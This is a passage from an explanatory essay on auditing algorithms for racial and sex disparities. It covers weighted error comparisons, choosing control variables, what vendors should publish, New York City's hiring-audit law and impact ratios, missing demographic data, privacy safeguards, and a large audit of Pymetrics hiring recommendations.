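Now suppose that 20% of group B's patients with low results fall ill, instead of 10%. Group B's accuracy drops to 70%. Across both groups, predictions for patients with low results are now right 86.2% of the time, so the weighted accuracy is 73.1%. The remaining difference of about 3 points arises because a low result carries a higher risk of illness in group B, and the hospital should find out why.

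Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census survey data, grouped by race and ethnicity. When a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, information other than race and ethnicity explained much of the performance gap between groups. When a model predicted who had public health insurance, that information generally did not explain much of the gap, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

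A model can perform badly and still show a difference of zero. If the hospital reversed its rule and predicted illness only for patients with low results, its accuracy would be 16% for group A and 25% for group B. The weighted comparison would still give zero for both, because the rule is equally bad for everyone with the same result. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend using the weighted comparison alongside ordinary error rates.

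Records can also be unrepresentative. If people in group B go to hospital only when they are seriously ill, the records will overstate the risk that a given test result carries for the rest of the group. An auditor cannot detect this from ordinary or weighted error rates without knowing, or assuming, how people came to be in the records.

### Can controls explain away an injustice?

A critic could reasonably be alarmed that the hospital's gap disappears when test results are held fixed. Suppose group B has more high results because the city built a polluting road through its neighbourhood. The weighted comparison shows no gap because it adjusts for test results, whatever caused them. But for every 1,000 people in group B, the hospital still flags 200 who would have stayed well, compared with 80 in group A.

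Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that if an analysis of skin tone controls for traits that skin tone influences, those traits can "explain away" its effect. This is hard to avoid with race, because race affects where people live, what they earn and how often the police stop them. If employers have long refused to hire Black applicants, comparing only applicants with equal experience leaves part of that harm out of the result.

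Hair raises the same difficulty in a face audit. If a classifier fails on short-haired women, and more darker-skinned women have short hair, a vendor could control for hair length and report a smaller gap. The adjusted figure would help an engineer decide what to fix, but the software would still have misclassified the same women.

Defenders of controls can reply that the right ones depend on the question. An auditor who wants to know who bears the errors should report the error rates without controls. An auditor who wants to know whether software responds to skin tone itself has to change the skin tone and keep everything else the same. Holding test results fixed is correct when the question is whether a hospital's model uses them equally well for both groups. None of these comparisons can establish whether a policy that contributed to a gap was justified.

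This reply is right, but it doesn't settle who should choose the question. A vendor has an interest in choosing a question whose answer is "no difference", and almost any gap will shrink with enough controls. Pfohl and colleagues say auditors should choose controls using knowledge of how the data arose, but they don't settle when it is justifiable to control for unequal outcomes at all.

An auditor should be most suspicious of a control variable that the practice being examined helped produce. For example, if an audit of a court's risk tool holds prior arrests fixed, the comparison will leave out the effect of any bias in policing.

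## Publishing an audit and checking someone else's

Suppose a vendor announces that its face recognition software has a false positive rate of 0.2% for Black people and 0.1% for white people. A buyer can do very little with those two figures. They might come from 500 people or 50,000, the people might have chosen their own labels or a classifier might have guessed them, and at another match threshold the ratio might be 1 or 20. Before anyone else could judge the claim, the vendor would have to publish at least this:

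| What to publish | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The category scheme and the reason for it | Whether the groups suit the technology and the likely harm |
| Who assigned the labels, and how often they agreed | Whether labelling mistakes could have created or hidden the gap |
| The number of people and errors in each group | How much of the gap could be chance |
| Everyone left out, and why | Whether the missing people could change the result |
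| The threshold and, for a search, the database | Whether the rates apply to the buyer's own setting |
| A range of plausible values for each gap | Whether "no difference" means equal rates or a small test |
| Results under at least one other grouping | Whether the finding depends on where the lines lie |

An auditor who has calculated the rates already has most of this information. The counts should cover people as well as photographs, since one person can account for several errors. Leaving people out can change which group has the worst result. In Gender Shades, including the darker-skinned men whose faces Face++ apparently never detected would have done so. Reporting the rates under a second grouping makes it harder for an auditor to try several schemes and publish only the most convenient one.

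Barocas and colleagues also recommend reporting error rates instead of success rates, citing a NIST warning that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. If a door system's true positive rate falls from 99% to 98%, twice as many employees are locked out, even though the two rates look almost the same.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and presents much of this information in a standard form. It lists the model's intended uses, the test data, the metrics and thresholds, and the results for each group and combination of groups. A card makes omissions easier to spot, but a company can fill in every heading and still use two groups so broad that they hide differences in error rates within each group.

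ProPublica released its COMPAS data and code along with its findings. Other researchers could then challenge its choice of statistic by recalculating the results, which they could not have done from a summary table.

### Exploratory and confirmatory evaluations

A reader also needs to know whether an audit was meant to be confirmatory or exploratory. Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation confirmatory if its designers state a hypothesis beforehand and account for the other factors that could affect performance. In an exploratory evaluation, designers look more freely for possible gaps, which a later confirmatory evaluation can test. In their view, most well-known evaluations are exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

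Gender Shades used fairly uniform official portraits, but it did not record pose or lighting or account for age, expression, hairstyle or glasses, so it did not establish what caused the gap in error rates.

An exploratory audit can be enough for some decisions. If a county wants to know whether its court tool wrongly flagged more Black defendants than white ones last year, it can count last year's cases without generalizing to anyone else. For a confirmatory audit, the auditor should publish a dated plan before the test, so readers can check which comparisons the auditor chose in advance.

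How the auditor handled other factors, such as glasses and lighting, limits what the audit can rule out. If everyone tested is without glasses, glasses can't explain a gap, but the audit could miss software that fails mainly on women who wear them. To claim there is no gap, an auditor has to test people with and without glasses, and in good and bad light.

### How companies choose what to test

Companies often keep their own evaluations private, so outsiders learn about them mostly from interviews. Madaio and colleagues spoke to 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams also attended workshops where each planned a disaggregated evaluation of its own product.

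Commercial pressure affected the choice of error rate for one team making fraud detection software for money-transfer companies. Fraud auditors wanted the software to be strict, while the business side wanted it to block fewer clients. A manager said the customer defined the best metric, and the team gave in to the business side. The people whose transfers the software might wrongly block took no part in the discussion.

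Teams also had more groups than they could test. They ranked the groups by how serious they imagined the harm to be, how easily they could get data or fix a problem, how bad the publicity would be, and which markets mattered most to the business. One participant mentioned speakers of British English as a group whose problems the team could fix quickly, though the product is unlikely to serve these speakers worst.

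Privacy rules kept several teams from collecting demographic data. Some considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs, but a participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

The sample is small, most of the teams worked on language products, and the interviews are several years old. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness, so these teams were probably more interested in the subject than most. Still, the interviews are a good reason to ask a company why it tested the groups it did. The company may honestly answer that it had data on those groups, but that doesn't show they were most at risk.

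### New York City fixes the groups in advance

A law can specify which groups an audit compares, rather than leaving the choice to the company. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, using the racial, ethnic and sex categories that employers already use to report their workforce to the federal government. Employers may use a tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The city's implementing rule, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, requires results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together.

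The required statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

In the city's invented example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the highest rate of any group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice disadvantages a group.

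An impact ratio compares selection rates, not error rates, so it has the same limits as demographic parity. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to pass.

Fixing the groups stops a vendor from choosing ones that make its results look better, and it makes audits easier to compare. But the city's seven racial and ethnic groups put Indian and Chinese applicants together and have no Middle Eastern category. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor could add finer groups, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that almost nobody went beyond the required ones. The international standard for biometric tests also fixes the summary measures, which stops vendors from picking the most favorable ones, though the required measures may not be the ones a particular buyer needs.

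### Small groups and unknown applicants

The city lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

Ratios for tiny groups should be read with caution because a single selection can change them a lot. In the city's example, Native American women are the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected seven of 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

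But the 2% rule is based on a group's share of the data, while the reliability of a group's selection rate depends on how many people are in it. In the city's second example, which has 168 applicants, four Pacific Islander men are a large enough share that the auditor must report a ratio for them. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, although that is enough people to measure a selection rate to within about two percentage points. A minimum number of people would make more sense.

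Applicants whose race nobody recorded are a bigger problem. The city's example mentions 250 people of unknown sex or race and leaves them out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues work out how much difference such people could make by supposing that all of them belong to one group:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown).

For the Black applicants in the example, the lower limit is 170/640, or 26.6%, and the upper limit is 420/640, or 65.6%. If the white rate stays the same, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with 0.84 in the table.

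Those limits are extreme, because the 250 people are unlikely to all be Black. An auditor can narrow the limits by publishing how many of the applicants of unknown race the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 115 of the 250, then in the worst case all 135 it rejected were Black and none of the 115 it selected were. The Black selection rate would then be 170/525, or 32.4%, and the ratio would be 0.63. In the best case, the ratio would be 1.09.

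New York City does not let auditors fill in missing race data by guessing, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). This avoids labelling errors but leaves many audits short of data. Auditors may then use other employers' records or made-up "test data". The department has not set a standard for test data or defined a statistically significant audit.

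### What the published hiring audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of them. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Where the reports gave the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed these applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the others.

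An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This more favorable result may not conflict with the other finding, because it counts ratios rather than audits. The remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for each of the 13 reports to contain one.

Gerchick and colleagues found some worthless test data, including scores from a random number generator and a dataset in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Other reports, from different employers, shared many identical figures for the same vendor's tools, apparently because the auditor had pooled the employers' data. A job applicant reading such a report can't tell how many of the people in it applied to that employer.

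For tools that score applicants, the city defines the selection rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. Employers often use a different cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each of two groups score above the median, but only the top 20 of the 200 get an interview, 15 from one group and five from the other. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1.00, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

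Employers may also be more likely to publish favourable audits. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a search of 267 employers found only 14 audit reports. The researchers suspected that lawyers advise some employers to withhold bad results, because breaking this law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. That is plausible but hard to prove, since employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

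In December 2025, the state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law does not require an employer to change anything even if it publishes a very poor ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

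Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file audits in a public repository and keep old versions online, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. They also want published rules for what counts as a pass. One auditor had declared that tools "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

### Should anyone collect racial data?

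Better audits would require recording more people's race, but there is a serious case against doing so. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) warn in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that anyone who obtains the data can use it to discriminate. People who fear this may withhold information or change how they behave, as happened when Grindr users learned that the dating app had shared their HIV status with outside firms.

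An organization can also find new uses for data it already holds. The US government built PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In 2020, officials began using it to help decide whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic.

Categories can become more rigid the more they are used. Each person has to be assigned to one, and readers who keep seeing results by race may come to think that the groups themselves explain the differences. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as studying race instead of racism. They add that a company that holds the data also gets to decide what counts as fair.

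The main counterargument is that harm can go unnoticed without data on race. Early in the pandemic, many American states and localities did not record the race of Covid-19 patients, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Software can discriminate through postcodes or work histories even if its data has no race column, and its victims then have no figures to use as evidence. A company can also benefit from not knowing, because knowing about discrimination and failing to fix it creates legal liability.

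The objections are strongest against a permanent record of every user's race, and weaker against a test like the National Physical Laboratory's, in which a few hundred volunteers described their own ethnicity. But a test on volunteers can't show whom a hiring tool has actually turned away. Recruiting them also puts the work of finding the problem on the groups most likely to be harmed by it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

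One safeguard, k-anonymity, merges or blurs records until at least k people share every combination of identifying details. With k set at 10, nobody could pick out the only Native American woman over 60 in a dataset, but an auditor could no longer report on a group of four people defined by a combination of traits. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is in the data. If the noise typically changes a count by three, 200 errors among 1,000 people still give a rate close to 20%, but two errors among ten people could be reported as none or five. Both methods hide the most information about the small groups that audits most often overlook.

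Secure multiparty computation avoids some of this by letting organizations add up data that none of them can read. In a simple version, each person's answer is 1 if they are Black and the system made an error about them, and 0 otherwise. Software splits each answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two organizations.

| Person | Answer | Sent to the first organization | Sent to the second organization |
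|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | −36 |
| Second | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 54 | −53 |
| Total | 2 | 79 | −77 |

Each organization publishes only its total, and 79 − 77 gives the two errors. Neither organization can work out anyone's answer unless the two share their lists. The method doesn't give people any say over the categories or what happens to the results.

Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data trusts, in which an independent trustee looks after the data, and data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and govern it together. Members could choose the categories and decide which audits to allow. Some Indigenous nations already run their own data collection and have rejected outsiders' definitions of who belongs. Companies have little reason to deal with such bodies unless a law or public pressure makes them.

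Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024 and before its amendment in 2026, the provider of a high-risk system could use racial data to detect and correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The provider had to restrict access to the racial data, could not pass it to anyone else, and had to delete it after correcting the bias. These conditions reduce the danger of misuse, but they also make it harder for an outsider to repeat the audit.

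### Eight questions, and one hiring audit

Pymetrics, a hiring software firm that advertised its product as free of bias, had applicants play online games and used how they played to decide whether to recommend them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) audited about 4.2 million of these applications, made to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The questions below could be asked of any audit.

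| Question | Answer for this audit |
|---|---|
| Who ran it, and could the vendor change it? | University researchers; the vendor supplied the data but had no veto |
| What did they count? | Recommendations, which are not errors |
| Which groups, and why those? | Asian, Black, Hispanic and white, following US official categories, though many applicants lived elsewhere |
| Who assigned the labels? | The applicants |
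| Who is missing? | About 60% of applicants, who have no race on record, and positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave theirs |
| What threshold did they use? | A score of 0.5, though some employers divided applicants into finer tiers |
| How did they allow for chance? | A significance test for each position, corrected for the number of tests |
| Does another grouping change the result? | Yes, a great deal |

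With all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No group's ratio was below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants and 5.3% disadvantaged Asian applicants. Combining positions can hide these disparities because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white applicants apply for each of two jobs. If one job's model recommends 30% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and the other's recommends 70% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, both groups average 50%.

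The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not a share of all 1,746 in the dataset. Those 82 positions received almost 40,000 applications from Black people. If the software had recommended these applications at the same rate as those from the most favoured group, it would have recommended about 11,500 more, which implies an average gap of 29 percentage points.

A position counted only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The test divides the difference between two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, by its typical chance error:

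z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the selection rate for both groups together and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. A result of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black ones, a ratio of 0.75. With 20 people in each group, z is 0.95 and the position passes. With 200 in each, z is 3.0 and it fails.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces the number of positions found to disadvantage Black applicants from 136 to 82. The corrected figure is the better guide to how common the problem is, but the researchers acknowledge that a regulator investigating one employer may reasonably care about the uncorrected result for that employer's position.

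The missing data is harder to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm, because they could not count people who gave no race or test positions where too few applicants gave one. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the selection rates could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the Black applicants withheld their race. If the software recommended fewer than about 41% of that half, and the white rate stayed the same, even the combined impact ratio would drop below 0.8.

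The researchers signed non-disclosure agreements about company information and publish results by occupation, so a rejected applicant still cannot look up the results for the job they applied for.
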